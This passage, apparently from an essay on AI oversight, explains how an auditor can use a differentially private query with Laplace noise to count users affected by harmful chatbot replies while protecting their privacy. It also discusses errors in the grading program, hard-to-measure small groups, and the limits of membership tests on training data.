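1. A grading program reads the conversations on the developer's server and marks each user as affected or not. The auditor sees none of the text.
2. The program counts users, not replies, so one person can change the total by at most 1. If it counted replies, someone with 500 harmful ones could change the total by 500, and hiding that person would take 500 times as much noise.
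3. The developer and the auditor agree on ε = 0.1. The interface adds Laplace noise with a standard deviation of √2/0.1, or about 14.
4. The interface releases one number, perhaps 2,011. It will be within 30 of the true count about 95% of the time.

The auditor can report that about 0.02% of users were affected, and the noise hardly changes that figure. Suppose someone uses the published figure to work out whether a particular user was among the 2,000. If they accept false alarms 5% of the time, they can detect an affected user at most 5.5% of the time. The same inequality that made the audit of a whole model useless protects the user here, and it barely affects the audit's result.

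The grading program could cause a much larger error than the noise. If it wrongly marked one unaffected user in 1,000, it would add about 10,000 people to the count and make the problem look six times as common. To correct for this, the auditor would need to know how often the program makes mistakes. The surest way to find out is to have someone read a sample of real conversations. That person should be vetted and supervised like any researcher who handles medical records.

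Small groups are also hard to measure. If 3,000 of the users wrote in a rare language and six of them were affected, the noise would hide the result. One question about a whole year would work better than twelve monthly ones, because the interface would add noise only once.

The noise protects users' privacy well, but the developer may be more worried about revealing the number 2,000. It could refuse the query and cite privacy anyway. An official with the power to order the query would have little reason to accept this excuse. The official would still need assurance that the logs were complete, because differential privacy can't restore conversations the developer has deleted.

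An auditor could use a similar query to estimate how many people's medical notes are in a training dataset. But the method would not reliably tell a novelist whether the dataset includes her book. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) explains that differential privacy limits any test of whether one particular item was in the data. If it protected each book at ε = 1, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect her book, when present, at most 13.6% of the time. The interface should therefore give exact answers about published works and add noise only to protect private individuals.
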